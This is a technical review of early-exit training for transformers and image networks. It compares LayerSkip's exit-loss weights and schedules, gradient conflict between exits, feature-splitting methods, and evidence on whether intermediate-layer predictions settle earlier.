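Layer dropout makes the model less reliant on any one late layer, but does little to prepare it to exit at a middle layer. With $p_{\max}=0.1$ and independent draws, the last two layers are both off about once in 100 examples, and the last three about once in 1,150. A state from layer 15 would practically never reach the head through layer dropout, so only the exit losses train the head on such states. Layer dropout can still be useful by itself. *Don't Drop Dropout* reports that it can lower a language model's loss while reducing the computation needed for training.

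### How LayerSkip weights its exits

Elhoushi and colleagues gave every layer an exit and chose one head that all the exits share, because this speeds up training, uses less memory and makes the model easier to deploy. Llama 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one head has about 131 million parameters. Separate heads for the other 31 layers would add about 4 billion parameters to a model of 7 billion.

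When the exits share a head, the exit losses also push the layers towards a common format, because the head has to read every layer with the same weights. A separate head can learn the format of the one layer it reads, much as a trained probe does.

The total loss at step $t$ is a weighted average of the cross-entropies at all the exits:

$$J = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \tilde e(t,l)\, \mathrm{CE}(g(x_{l+1}),\, y), \qquad \tilde e(t,l) = \frac{C(t,l)\,e(l)}{\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} C(t,i)\,e(i)}$$

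The switch $C(t,l)$ is 1 if the exit is on at that step and 0 if it is off. The division makes the weights of the active exits add up to 1. Before this normalisation, the weights are

$$e(l) = \begin{cases} e_{\text{scale}} \sum_{i=0}^{l} i & \text{if } l < L-1 \\[4pt] L-1 + e_{\text{scale}} \sum_{i=0}^{L-2} i & \text{if } l = L-1 \end{cases}$$

The weights grow roughly with the square of depth, because the sum of the numbers from 0 to $l$ is $l(l+1)/2$. Elhoushi and colleagues give later layers more weight because predicting from them is easier. The setting $e_{\text{scale}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the final loss remains.

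For 32 layers, $e_{\text{scale}} = 0.2$ and every exit enabled, the last layer has a weight of $31 + 0.2 \times 465 = 124$. The other 31 layers' weights add up to 992, so the total is 1,116.

| Layer index | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 24 | 2.2% |
| 23 | 55.2 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 93 | 8.3% |
| 31 (last) | 124 | 11.1% |

The final prediction has the largest single weight, but it is only about a ninth of the total. Most of the rest belongs to exits in the upper half of the network. The lower 16 layers together have 12 per cent, and the exit after the first layer has none. Early exits usually predict worse, so their share of the loss is larger than their share of the weight.

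When every exit is on, $e_{\text{scale}}$ has most of its effect at very small values. The last layer's share of the total loss weight falls from 42 per cent at 0.01 to 13.5 per cent at 0.1, but only from 11 per cent at 0.2 to 9 per cent at 1.0.

### The rotating and gradual schedules

Elhoushi and colleagues found that supervising every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. Part of the slowdown comes from the head, which has to score the whole vocabulary again for each exit. They therefore tried two schedules that switch exits on and off.

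The rotating schedule turns on every $R$th exit and shifts the pattern by one layer at each step. With 32 layers and $R=8$, one step might use exits 0, 8, 16 and 24, and the next step exits 1, 9, 17 and 25. Each step then applies the head to four layers instead of 32.

The paper makes no exception for the last layer, so its formulas, taken literally, turn the final loss off on seven steps out of eight. This reading fits the stated number of times the output head is applied per step, $L/R$ rounded up, but it is hard to believe for other settings. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 32-layer model from scratch for 50,000 steps with $R=31$. If the final loss were on only once in 31 steps, the top layer would have learned from about 1,600 of the 50,000 steps, yet the model's final predictions were nearly as accurate as an ordinary model's.

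In three of the experiments, $R$ is one less than the number of layers, which is the natural choice if the rotation covers only the intermediate exits and the final loss is always on. A LayerSkip-style trainer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, rotates through the intermediate layers one at a time and, by default, always includes the last layer. This trainer supports the second reading but does not prove it, because it is not the original training code.

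The difference matters a great deal for the weights, because LayerSkip normalises them again at every step. For 32 layers and $e_{\text{scale}}=0.2$, the shares are:

| Schedule | Share of the last layer | Share of the layer with index 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Every exit on | 11% | 2.2% |
| $R=8$, last layer rotates too | 59% on one step in 8, otherwise 0%; 7% on average | 11% on one step in 8; 1.4% on average |
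| $R=8$, last layer always on | 42 to 59%; 51% on average | 11% on one step in 8; 1.4% on average |
| $R=31$, last layer always on | 57 to 100%; 82% on average | 16% on one step in 31; 0.5% on average |

If the last layer's loss is applied at every step, LayerSkip is much closer to ordinary training than its weight formula implies. The final prediction then gets at least half of the total loss weight, and a mid-depth exit gets a strong training signal on a few steps and none on the rest.

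The gradual schedule starts with the last layer's exit and adds the next one down every $T/2L$ steps. All exits are on by the middle of training and stay on, so every layer is supervised at every step in the second half, which the rotating schedule avoids. Elhoushi and colleagues used the gradual schedule to fine-tune a 24-layer model for 5,800 steps, adding an exit about every 120 steps. With their setting of $e_{\text{scale}}=1$, the last layer's share of the total loss weight falls from 100 to 52 per cent when the second exit is added, and to 12 per cent by the midpoint.

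### One recipe, several starting points

LayerSkip is a family of training runs with different settings:

| Starting point and training data | Model | $p_{\max}$ | $e_{\text{scale}}$ | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, general text and code | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | 0.1 | 0.2 | Rotating, $R=8$ |
| Trained model, general text and code | Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rotating, $R=39$ |
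| Random weights, general text and code | Llama 1.5B, 24 layers | 0.1 | 0.2 | Rotating, $R=23$ |
| Random weights, general text and code | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | 0.2 | 0.2 | Rotating, $R=31$ |
| Trained model, code | Llama 1 7B, 32 layers | 0.1 | 1.0 | Rotating, $R=16$ |
| Trained model, turning spoken-style commands into structured form | Llama 1.5B, 24 layers | 0.2 | 1.0 | Gradual |

The experiments also use different comparison models. The two pretrained Llama 2 models were trained on another 52 billion tokens with the exit losses, but Elhoushi and colleagues compared them with the original models, which had no extra training. Any change could therefore come partly from the extra data. The runs from scratch avoid this problem because their ordinary counterparts were trained on the same 26 billion tokens. But the comparison is still uneven because models with layer dropout needed a higher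 learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. For the 7B model, it was 0.0008 with layer dropout and 0.0003 without.

### The methods compared

| Method | What has a loss | Head | Weights | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply supervised nets | Every hidden layer and the output | Separate classifiers, used only in training | Hidden losses stop counting below a threshold and may also fade with time | Random weights |
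| BranchyNet | One or two branches and the output | Separate, with extra layers of their own | Fixed; in one test, 1.0 for the first exit and 0.3 for the last | Network already trained on the task |
| Depth-Adaptive Transformer | All six decoder layers | Separate in one model, shared in the other | Equal | Random weights |
| LayerSkip | Every layer except the first, according to a schedule | The model's own head, shared | Rise roughly with the square of depth | Random weights or a trained model |

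In the BranchyNet test, the first exit had 77 per cent of the loss weight and accuracy improved, whereas LayerSkip gives its lowest exits almost no weight. BranchyNet's image networks were small enough to overfit their training data, so an early loss could improve the final prediction by limiting overfitting. The separate layers in each branch could also reduce the conflict between exits. A large language model sees most of its training text only once, so there is less overfitting to prevent, and LayerSkip's exits all share one head.

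## How do competing exit losses change the weights and hidden states?

When several exits have a loss, a layer's weights move according to the sum of the gradients from its own exit and every deeper one. For layer $i$, this sum is

$$G_i = \sum_{k \ge i} w_k\, g_i^{(k)}$$

where $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient of the loss at exit $k$ with respect to those weights, and $w_k$ is the weight of that loss. The sum includes the final prediction, which counts as the deepest exit.

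Suppose that a layer has only two weights, that there is one early exit and a final prediction, and that both losses have a weight of 1. The early exit's gradient is (2, 1). Training takes a small step against the sum of the two gradients, here 0.01 times its length. The change in each loss is then approximately

$$\Delta \ell_k \approx -0.01\; g^{(k)} \cdot \left(g^{(\text{early})} + g^{(\text{final})}\right)$$

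| Gradient of the final loss | Cosine with the early exit's gradient | Sum | Change in early loss | Change in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | (3, 3) | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.6 | (0, 2) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| (−6, 3) | −0.6 | (−4, 4) | +0.04 | −0.36 |

Without the final loss, the step would lower the early loss by 0.05. In the first row, the gradients point in similar directions, so each loss falls faster than it would alone. In the second row, they partly cancel, and both losses fall more slowly. Researchers call this gradient conflict. In the third row, the angle between the gradients is the same as in the second, but the final loss's gradient is three times as long, and the early loss rises.

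Gradient direction and gradient size are therefore separate problems. *MetaPOCS* (2026), which studies a multi-exit network that fills gaps in seismic data, measures them separately and compares two exits only on the weights both can update. It also warns that balancing gradient sizes better does not guarantee better output.

Conflict between exit losses can also affect where training ends. If two losses have gradients (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the gradients sum to zero and the weights stop changing, even though training on either loss alone could still reduce it. The model's final prediction is then a compromise between the two losses.

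Kaplan, Rodio and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Collaborative Inference Systems*, give a plausible reason for conflict between exit losses. A shallow exit may need the layers just below it to concentrate on classification, while a deeper exit may need the same layers to extract basic features that later layers can develop.

### Interference between early and late exits

Early evidence that exit losses compete came from image classifiers. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) added an intermediate classifier to a ResNet, an image network whose layers add updates to their input much as a transformer's do. They tried the classifier at six positions, weighted the intermediate and final losses equally, and trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The intermediate classifier reduced the final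 one's accuracy by up to 7 per cent, with larger drops when it was attached to an earlier layer.

Huang and colleagues suggested that the early loss made the lower layers discard information that the upper layers needed. A DenseNet, in which every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers directly, lost much less accuracy. They therefore built dense connections into their design, MSDNet, so that later layers could bypass features shaped by an early exit. The DenseNet result fits their explanation, but they measured only accuracy and did not directly test whether the lower layers discarded information.

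Deeper exits can also harm earlier ones. In *ADC-RANet*, Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026) studied RANet, an image network that first processes a low-resolution copy of an image and continues to higher resolutions if needed. The network reached 68.3 per cent accuracy at the first exit and 70.7 per cent at the second when trained with only its lowest-resolution classifiers, but 67.5 and 69.7 per cent when trained with all of its classifiers.

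They also varied the loss weights in their improved version of RANet. When they applied cross-entropy only to the late exits and trained each early exit to imitate the next one, the best accuracy at a medium computing budget rose from about 77 to 78 per cent. Doubling or quadrupling the cross-entropy weight of the early exits barely improved those exits and made the late ones worse.

The last exit often loses less accuracy than it did in the ResNet experiment above. In *A Closer Look at Branch Classifiers of Multi-exit Architectures* (2022), Lin, Ji and colleagues added three branches to an 18-layer ResNet and trained it on ImageNet. The last exit's accuracy was 69.3 per cent with joint training and 69.8 per cent when they trained only the branches and left the main network unchanged. Each branch had several layers of its own, which may have reduced the pressure on the main network to produce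 an early answer.

### Dividing a layer's features between exits

If shared weights cause the conflict, one remedy is to share fewer of them. *Deep Feature Surgery* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides each layer's features into two groups. A fraction $\beta$ is shared, and the deeper exits' losses update the weights that produce it. The rest belong to the layer's own exit, and only that exit's loss updates the weights that produce them.

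If the first layer of a four-exit network has 64 features and $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss at exit 1 trains the weights behind 32 features, and the losses at exits 2, 3 and 4 train the weights behind the other 32. This removes the conflict between exit 1 and the deeper exits at this layer, but exits 2, 3 and 4 can still conflict with one another.

The division applies only to the gradients. When the network makes a prediction, all 64 features go to both the first exit's classifier and the next layer, so no part of the network has fewer inputs. Blocking some of the gradients also reduces the computation in each training step by up to a sixth.

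On CIFAR-100, the method raised MSDNet's accuracy from 64.1 to 72.5 per cent at the first exit and from 73.9 to 79.6 per cent at the last. On ImageNet, the gains were 5.2 and 1.5 percentage points. Gong and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of the improvement. When Severino de Araujo and colleagues adapted the method to RANet, accuracy rose by 1.2 points at the first exit and fell by 0.2 at the last. They suggest that RANet's later exits need to update the features that the method reserves for earlier exits.

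The choice of $\beta$ shows that dividing the features does not remove the trade-off. In a small network called VGG7-64, trained on CIFAR-100, the accuracies were as follows:

| Share of features trained by deeper exits ($\beta$) | First exit | Last exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.8% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 70.6% |
| 0.9 | 17.9% | 73.1% |

The last exit is most accurate when losses from deeper exits train most of each layer's features. When $\beta$ is 0.1, nine tenths of each layer's features learn only from the nearest exit's loss, and the last exit's accuracy drops by more than seven points.

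### Joint, disjoint and mixed training compared

Deep Feature Surgery changes which weights an exit can update, while Kubaty and colleagues varied when exits can update the backbone's weights. Exits update these weights from the start in joint training, only after ordinary training in mixed training, and never in disjoint training.

The percentages below are test accuracies when the network may use an average of 25 or 100 per cent of the full model's computation. Each input leaves at the first exit whose prediction is confident enough. ViT-T and ViT-S are small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. BERT is a text transformer, used here to classify newsgroup messages by topic.

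| Model and data | Disjoint, 25% / 100% | Joint, 25% / 100% | Mixed, 25% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 10.22 / 71.61 | 36.39 / 68.39 | 35.91 / 71.20 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 10.23 / 78.38 | 50.10 / 76.44 | 49.50 / 78.33 |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 28.33 / 63.99 | 40.87 / 66.49 | 41.65 / 70.25 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 52.57 / 73.79 | 62.84 / 74.17 | 62.24 / 75.88 |
| BERT, newsgroups | 68.53 / 85.69 | 84.24 / 84.41 | 84.99 / 85.25 |

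The lower layers of an ordinary ViT-T contain little that a simple exit can use to classify ImageNet images. Letting exit losses change the layers more than triples the accuracy of an exit at a quarter of the computation. Adding these losses after ordinary training works about as well as including them from the beginning.

At full computation, joint training lowers ViT-T's ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while mixed training lowers it by 0.4, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the exit losses improved even the full model. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so the additional losses may limit overfitting, as Teerapittayanon and colleagues suggested for BranchyNet.

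Mixed training was clearly less accurate than disjoint training at the last exit in one experiment that resembles how developers adapt large pretrained models. Kubaty and colleagues took a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. At full computation, disjoint training reached 89.95 per cent accuracy, mixed training 88.23 and joint training 87.85, so starting from good weights did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy at the last exit.

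### Which exits shape the weights?

To see which exits have the most influence during training, Kubaty and colleagues measured "gradient dominance", the cosine between one exit's gradient and the total:

$$\mathrm{GD}_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_{\text{total}}}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{total}} \rVert}$$

*Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) argues that the deepest exits may dominate the layers they share with earlier exits. Kubaty and colleagues found that the deepest exits did dominate in a 50-layer ResNet under mixed training, but under joint training the middle exits had the gradients closest to the total gradient.

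The measure compares only the directions of gradients, so its name overstates what it measures. An exit with a tiny gradient scores 1 if that gradient points the same way as the total gradient, even if removing the exit would change almost nothing. A middle exit may also score high because its gradient resembles those of the exits on both sides.

Changing the loss weights gives more direct evidence that the balance between exits matters. When Kubaty and colleagues gave deeper exits more weight, accuracy at full computation rose by 1.06 points in joint training but only 0.25 in mixed training. At a quarter of the computation, accuracy fell by 1.70 points in joint training and 1.08 in mixed training. Joint training therefore seems to give the last exit too little influence, and the ordinary training that comes first in mixed training largely corrects this.

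The regimes also lead to different weights. Kubaty and colleagues took pairs of trained 20-layer ResNets and blended their weights in varying proportions:

$$\Theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_A + \lambda\,\Pi\,\Theta_B$$

The blend is model A at $\lambda = 0$ and model B at $\lambda = 1$. The permutation $\Pi$ reorders B's units to match A's as closely as possible, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. If the loss stays low for every blend, the two models lie in the same region, or basin, of the loss landscape.

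The blends of mixed and disjoint models kept a low loss, but blends with a jointly trained model passed through a region of high loss, so joint training had ended in a different basin. This fits the ImageNet results, where the mixed models' accuracy stayed close to that of the disjoint models at full computation.

But the result does not isolate the effect of the exit losses. Mixed and disjoint training both begin with ordinary training, while joint training does not, so this difference could explain much of the separation. The natural baseline would be the barrier between two ordinary models that started from different random weights. Models in different basins may also still process an input in the same way.

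### What rank and mutual information reveal about hidden states

Kubaty and colleagues then collected the hidden states of many inputs at one layer into a matrix, with one row per input, and computed its numerical rank. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary by more than a negligible amount. If a layer has 500 features but all its states lie close to a 60-dimensional subspace, the matrix's numerical rank is about 60.

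In the ordinary network, the rank was high in the early layers and lower in the deep ones. It rose across the layers when training the exits also changed those layers, and mixed training brought it to about the same level as joint training. Kubaty and colleagues interpret the higher rank as the greater expressiveness that the layers need to support several classifiers.

The change in rank shows that the exit losses altered the layers and not only the heads. It doesn't show that the additional directions are useful, because random noise also has a high rank. Rank also doesn't measure whether the final head can read a state. In the earlier "cup" and "pot" example, swapping the two numbers changes the logit lens's prediction, but swapping them in every state of a set would leave the set's rank the same.

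The second measurement was mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, which is how much information a hidden state $Z$ contains about the input $X$. Exit-trained networks had higher estimates than an ordinary network in the early layers and lower estimates in the last ones. The difference was larger in joint training than in mixed training.

These estimates should be read with caution. When each layer computes its state only from the previous state, the true value can't rise with depth, because no layer can recover lost information. Some of the estimated curves do rise, which Kubaty and colleagues attribute to how hard the quantity is to estimate for states with many dimensions. If every input in a finite set produces a different state, even slightly, each state identifies its input exactly, so the true value is the same at every such layer. Differences between the estimates then reflect how spread out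 the states are more than how much information the network has lost. A high value also wouldn't show whether the information helps with the task.

Kubaty and colleagues trained ViT-T on Tiny ImageNet with exits of one or two layers. At a quarter of the computation, the second layer raised accuracy by 7.5 points in disjoint training, 3.1 in joint training and 0.9 in mixed training. The larger head helped most in disjoint training, where the layers below cannot adapt to it. This suggests that exit losses put the answer into a form that a simple head can read, leaving less decoding for a complex one.

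To test how much exits disturb hidden states, Lin and colleagues trained a small network to convert the states of a model with branches into those of the same model without them, then ran the remaining layers of the ordinary model on the result. Higher final accuracy indicated that the two sets of states had more in common. The states were most alike when the first branch had the most layers of its own and later branches had fewer.

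The final accuracies only partly agree with that result. In a VGG-16 network with six branch blocks in total, the last exit reached 73.38 per cent when most of the blocks were in the first branch and 73.07 per cent when most were in the third. The order was reversed in the ResNet, with 68.96 per cent for the first branch and 69.11 per cent for the third.

### Information loss when layers learn in isolation

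Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, appear to contradict the finding that early layers retain more information about the input. They divided a 32-layer ResNet into modules and trained each with its own classifier. No gradient passed from one module to another, so the final loss could update only the last module. The test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose steeply with the number of modules:

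| Modules | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

Wang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a network divided into modules and of an ordinary network. The divided network's first modules did much better than the same layers of the ordinary network, but its later modules added little. The ordinary network kept improving up to its last layer and eventually overtook the divided one.

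To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained one network to reconstruct the image from a hidden state and another to predict its class. In the ordinary model, information about the class stayed constant through the layers while information about the image gradually declined. In the divided model, both dropped within the first few modules. They conclude that a module trained on its own loss discards features that don't help reduce that loss, even when later layers could have used them. *Go beyond End-to-End Training* (2023) makes the same argument and stresses that the discarded information cannot be recovered.

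Their estimates also have a weakness, because a decoder may be too weak to extract information that is there. But Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding a training term that rewarded each module for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image. With 16 modules, replacing the original linear classifiers with larger ones lowered the error from 24.6 to 16.2 per cent. Adding the new term, with classifiers of the same larger size, lowered it further to 14.2 per cent. Discarded information therefore seems to be part of the problem, but the form of the local classifier matters at least as much.

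### When the two findings are compatible

The final loss can still update the lower layers in joint and mixed training, but not in Wang and colleagues' modules, and this difference is crucial. When lower layers trained with the final loss discard a feature that the upper layers need, that loss rises, and its gradient pushes them to restore the feature. This also explains why deeply supervised networks could benefit from hidden losses while the isolated modules did so badly.

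Kubaty and colleagues ran a version of both methods on the same networks. In what they call branch-wise training, each exit trains only its own section of the network, one section after another, while the earlier sections stay frozen. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 at full computation were:

| Network | Disjoint (ordinary layers) | Joint | Branch-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.79% | 74.17% | 66.75% |
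| MSDNet | 70.36% | 75.86% | 59.97% |
| ViT-T | 63.99% | 66.49% | 34.51% |

In all three networks, joint training did at least as well as ordinary training, while branch-wise training did much worse. The branch-wise ViT-T had already reached 32.41 per cent at a quarter of the computation, and the rest of the network added only about two points. MSDNet's dense connections let upper layers use earlier features directly, but this did not prevent the drop in performance, because the connections cannot supply a feature that none of the frozen layers learned.

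The order in which exits are added during training affects accuracy even when no layer is frozen. When Kubaty and colleagues began with the lowest exit and added deeper ones, ViT-T reached a final accuracy of 54.42 per cent. When they began with the last exit and added earlier ones, as LayerSkip's gradual schedule does, it reached 71.60 per cent. Lower layers trained first for an early exit may be hard to adapt to a deeper one later.

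Lin and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in their ResNet. Its last exit reached 67.6 per cent when they trained one stage at a time and 69.3 per cent when they trained jointly. Each branch had several layers, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that larger local classifiers reduce the harm.

Isolation can also be partial. Deep Feature Surgery reserves some features for one exit and trains them only on that exit's loss, while deeper losses train the rest. The accuracy of the last exit fell as the reserved share grew, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict. Very large weights on the early losses could have a similar effect in joint training, because the gradient from the final loss would then have little influence on the lower layers.

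The mutual information estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to. Lower layers that serve many exits should retain more information about the input, while isolated layers should retain less. The two teams also used different estimators, so the direction of the changes can be compared but not their size.

The final classifier in Huang and colleagues' jointly trained ResNet lost accuracy, but the cause remains uncertain. The lower layers may have discarded information despite the final loss, or they may have kept it in a form that the remaining layers could not use well. Training new upper layers on the frozen lower ones would help distinguish these explanations. If the new layers restored the lost accuracy, the lower layers must have kept the information.

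## Do predictions settle earlier in models trained with exit losses?

In most direct comparisons, exit-trained models reach their final prediction at a lower layer than ordinary models, and their middle layers predict far better. But the evidence on settling is thin, because only Jiang and colleagues counted settling layers in both kinds of model. Other teams measured first-match layers, accuracy at intermediate layers or the similarity of hidden states, and any of these can improve without the others.

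Suppose "cup" is the correct next token after "She poured the tea into the". One six-layer model might rank "pot" first from layer 2 onwards, so its prediction settles early but is wrong. Another might raise the probability of "cup" by the same small amount at every layer and rank it first only after layer 6, so its predictions change smoothly but settle late. A third might rank "cup" first after layer 2 but replace it with "pot" at layer 6, so its lower layers give the correct answer but its prediction settles only at the end.

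The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the effect of the exit losses. Ideally, both models start from the same weights and train on the same data for the same number of steps. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models with and without joint training. *LEAP* (Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn sentences into vectors. The table lists these comparisons alongside LayerSkip and the aligned training method of Jiang and colleagues.

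| Comparison | Starting point | Training data and length | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training, DeiT image models | Same | Same | Settling layers, accuracy, similarity |
| Aligned training, GPT-2 | Same trained model | Same text; 40,000 steps for the aligned model, no figure for the ordinary one | Settling layers, perplexity |
| LayerSkip, continued training | Same trained model | Extra tokens for the exit-trained model only: 52 billion for Llama 2, 419 billion for Llama 3 8B | Perplexity, accuracy |
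| LayerSkip, from scratch | Random weights | Same 26 billion tokens, but different learning rates | Accuracy |
| LayerSkip, fine-tuning on spoken-style commands | Same trained model | Same | Accuracy |
| Joint training of RoBERTa and BERT | Same pretrained models | Same tasks; no matched number of steps given | First-match layers, speed, accuracy |
| LEAP | Same | Same | Similarity, quality of sentence vectors |

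### Aligned training

Aligned training applies one shared head to every layer and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l\,\mathrm{CE}(g(x_l),\,y), \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}$$

The layer weights in the combined loss rise linearly with depth and add up to 1. In a 12-layer model, the first layer gets 1.3 per cent of the weight and the last gets 15.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues trained vision transformers with this loss on every second step and with the final loss alone on the other steps, because earlier work had found that using only the combined loss made the last layer less accurate. The final prediction therefore gets about 58 per cent of the loss weight on average. Weighting all layers equally improved the lower layers on ImageNet but made the last one worse.

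Jiang and colleagues tested aligned training on DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, and on a 12-layer GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In both models, more predictions settled in the lower layers after aligned training than after ordinary training. They plotted the counts layer by layer but gave no average shift, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other work.

Each layer's prediction is computed with the model's own output head. This favours the aligned model, because its head was trained on every layer, while the ordinary model's head was trained only on the last.

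In one relevant experiment, they trained DeiT on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The aligned model's lower layers were again more accurate. The paper does not make clear whether each layer had its own new classifier. If so, the result would show that the lower layers contained more usable information, not just that the original head could decode them better.

Jiang and colleagues also measured effective depth, the lowest layer at which accuracy reaches a chosen level. On the CIFAR-10 training images, an ordinary 12-layer model reached that level only at layer 12, while the aligned model reached it at about layer 7. On ImageNet, which is harder, the aligned model reached it at a later layer. Effective depth is based on accuracy, so it does not directly give the layer at which predictions settle.

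In ordinary models with 6 and 9 layers, accuracy also kept rising up to the last layer, so ordinary training seems to spread the computation across all the available layers. When Jiang and colleagues cut the aligned 12-layer model down to 6 or 9 layers, it was slightly more accurate than an ordinary model of the same depth.

In an early-exit test on ImageNet, each image left the model once its highest class probability passed a threshold. Most images went through every layer of the ordinary model, which reached 80.28 per cent accuracy. The aligned model reached 77.96 per cent and ran 1.36 times as fast, which corresponds to an average of 8.8 of its 12 layers. A version with separate heads reached 78.32 per cent and ran 1.42 times as fast.

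The aligned model's 2.3-point drop in accuracy may have occurred because the exit losses made the full model less accurate, because some images exited before the model reached its best answer, or both. Comparing the accuracy of both models with all layers running would separate these effects.

In GPT-2, aligned training lowered perplexity and raised next-token accuracy at the intermediate layers. Text generated from the lower layers was also less repetitive and closer in meaning to the prompt. These results show that the lower layers became better predictors, which is separate from the finding that predictions settle earlier.

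### First-match layers before and after joint training

Final predictions often appear before the last layer even in models trained without exit losses, so these models are the baseline for comparison. Shan and colleagues ran every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and recorded the first-match layer for each token. In the 32-layer 7B model, the average first-match layer was 23.49 for translation, 21.11 for news summaries and 20.67 for questions about stories. In the 40-layer 13B model, the averages were 25.5, 24.29 and 23.47.

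Shan and colleagues conclude that early exit is a natural capability of transformers. Their results support this in that the token the model finally predicts often ranks first several layers before the end. However, predictions may settle later than the average layers they report.

They then compared ordinary and jointly trained versions of RoBERTa and BERT, two 12-layer models that classify text. Joint training used one shared head for all exits. To find the greatest possible speed-up, they used an ideal rule that stopped each input at its first-match layer. The results for RoBERTa were as follows, with the ordinary model on the left of each arrow:

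| Task | Average first-match layer | Ideal speed-up | Score of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence acceptable?) | 3.17 → 2.26 | 2.52 → 2.96 | 56.24 → 54.29 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 1.32 → 2.94 | 3.52 → 2.59 | 88.23 → 86.78 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 5.44 → 2.27 | 1.80 → 2.85 | 93.09 → 92.53 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 5.50 → 1.83 | 1.76 → 3.08 | 91.32 → 91.11 |
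| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 8.00 → 3.92 | 2.07 → 2.93 | 72.56 → 67.87 |
| MNLI (implied, contradicted or neither?) | 7.01 → 2.75 | 1.48 → 2.59 | 87.76 → 87.59 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 3.83 → 2.34 | 2.43 → 2.94 | 94.26 → 94.04 |

The score is accuracy, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100. In BERT, joint training lowered the first-match layer and raised the ideal speed-up on all seven tasks. Across both models, it raised the ideal speed-up in 13 of 14 cases.

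The exception, RoBERTa on MRPC, illustrates a weakness of first-match layers. MRPC has only two possible answers, and about two thirds of the pairs do mean the same. Suppose that layer 1 answered "yes" to every pair and layer 2 answered "no" to every pair. If 68 per cent of the final answers were "yes", the average first-match layer would be

$$0.68 \times 1 + 0.32 \times 2 = 1.32$$

This is exactly the value for the ordinary model, although neither layer's answer in the example depends on the sentences. The paper doesn't show that RoBERTa behaved this way. Still, on a task with two answers, such a low first-match layer is poor evidence that the model had worked out the answer, and the rise to 2.94 may not mean that joint training delayed anything. Lucky matches like these would affect settling layers much less.

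Joint training lowered the full model's score on every task for both RoBERTa and BERT. The ideal rule always returns the full model's answer, so these drops come from the change in training, not from stopping too early. The largest drops were on RTE, where RoBERTa lost 4.7 points and BERT lost 7.9. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so these drops amount to 13 and 22 more mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned BERT on six of the same tasks. Their aligned model was more accurate than the ordinary model at every layer, including the last. The loss weights may explain part of the disagreement. Shan and colleagues write their joint loss as an unweighted sum, which gives the last of 12 layers about 8 per cent of the total weight, roughly half its share in the aligned loss.

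### Better predictions from LayerSkip's middle layers

Large language models show the greatest improvement in the middle layers. Elhoushi and colleagues compared Llama models before and after continued training with LayerSkip, reading one prediction halfway up each model and another at the last layer. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, middle layer | Wikipedia perplexity, last layer | MMLU accuracy, middle layer | MMLU accuracy, last layer |
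|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 38.9% → 40.2% | 46.0% → 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 49.2% → 52.9% | 55.2% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 27.6% → 38.1% | 66.5% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 25.8% → 25.9% | 31.2% → 24.8% |

In the ordinary model, applying the output head at layer 16 gives a perplexity of 110,000. Giving every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would give about 128,000, so the head can extract almost no useful information from that layer. After LayerSkip training, the perplexity at layer 16 is 12.2, and the upper half of the network still lowers it to 5.38.

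Better middle-layer perplexity does not guarantee usable answers. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, Llama 2 7B's middle-layer accuracy rose from 0.6 to 11.8 per cent, while the full model reached 56.8 per cent. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that errors compound when an answer has several tokens. If each token were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a five-token answer would be fully right about a third of the time.

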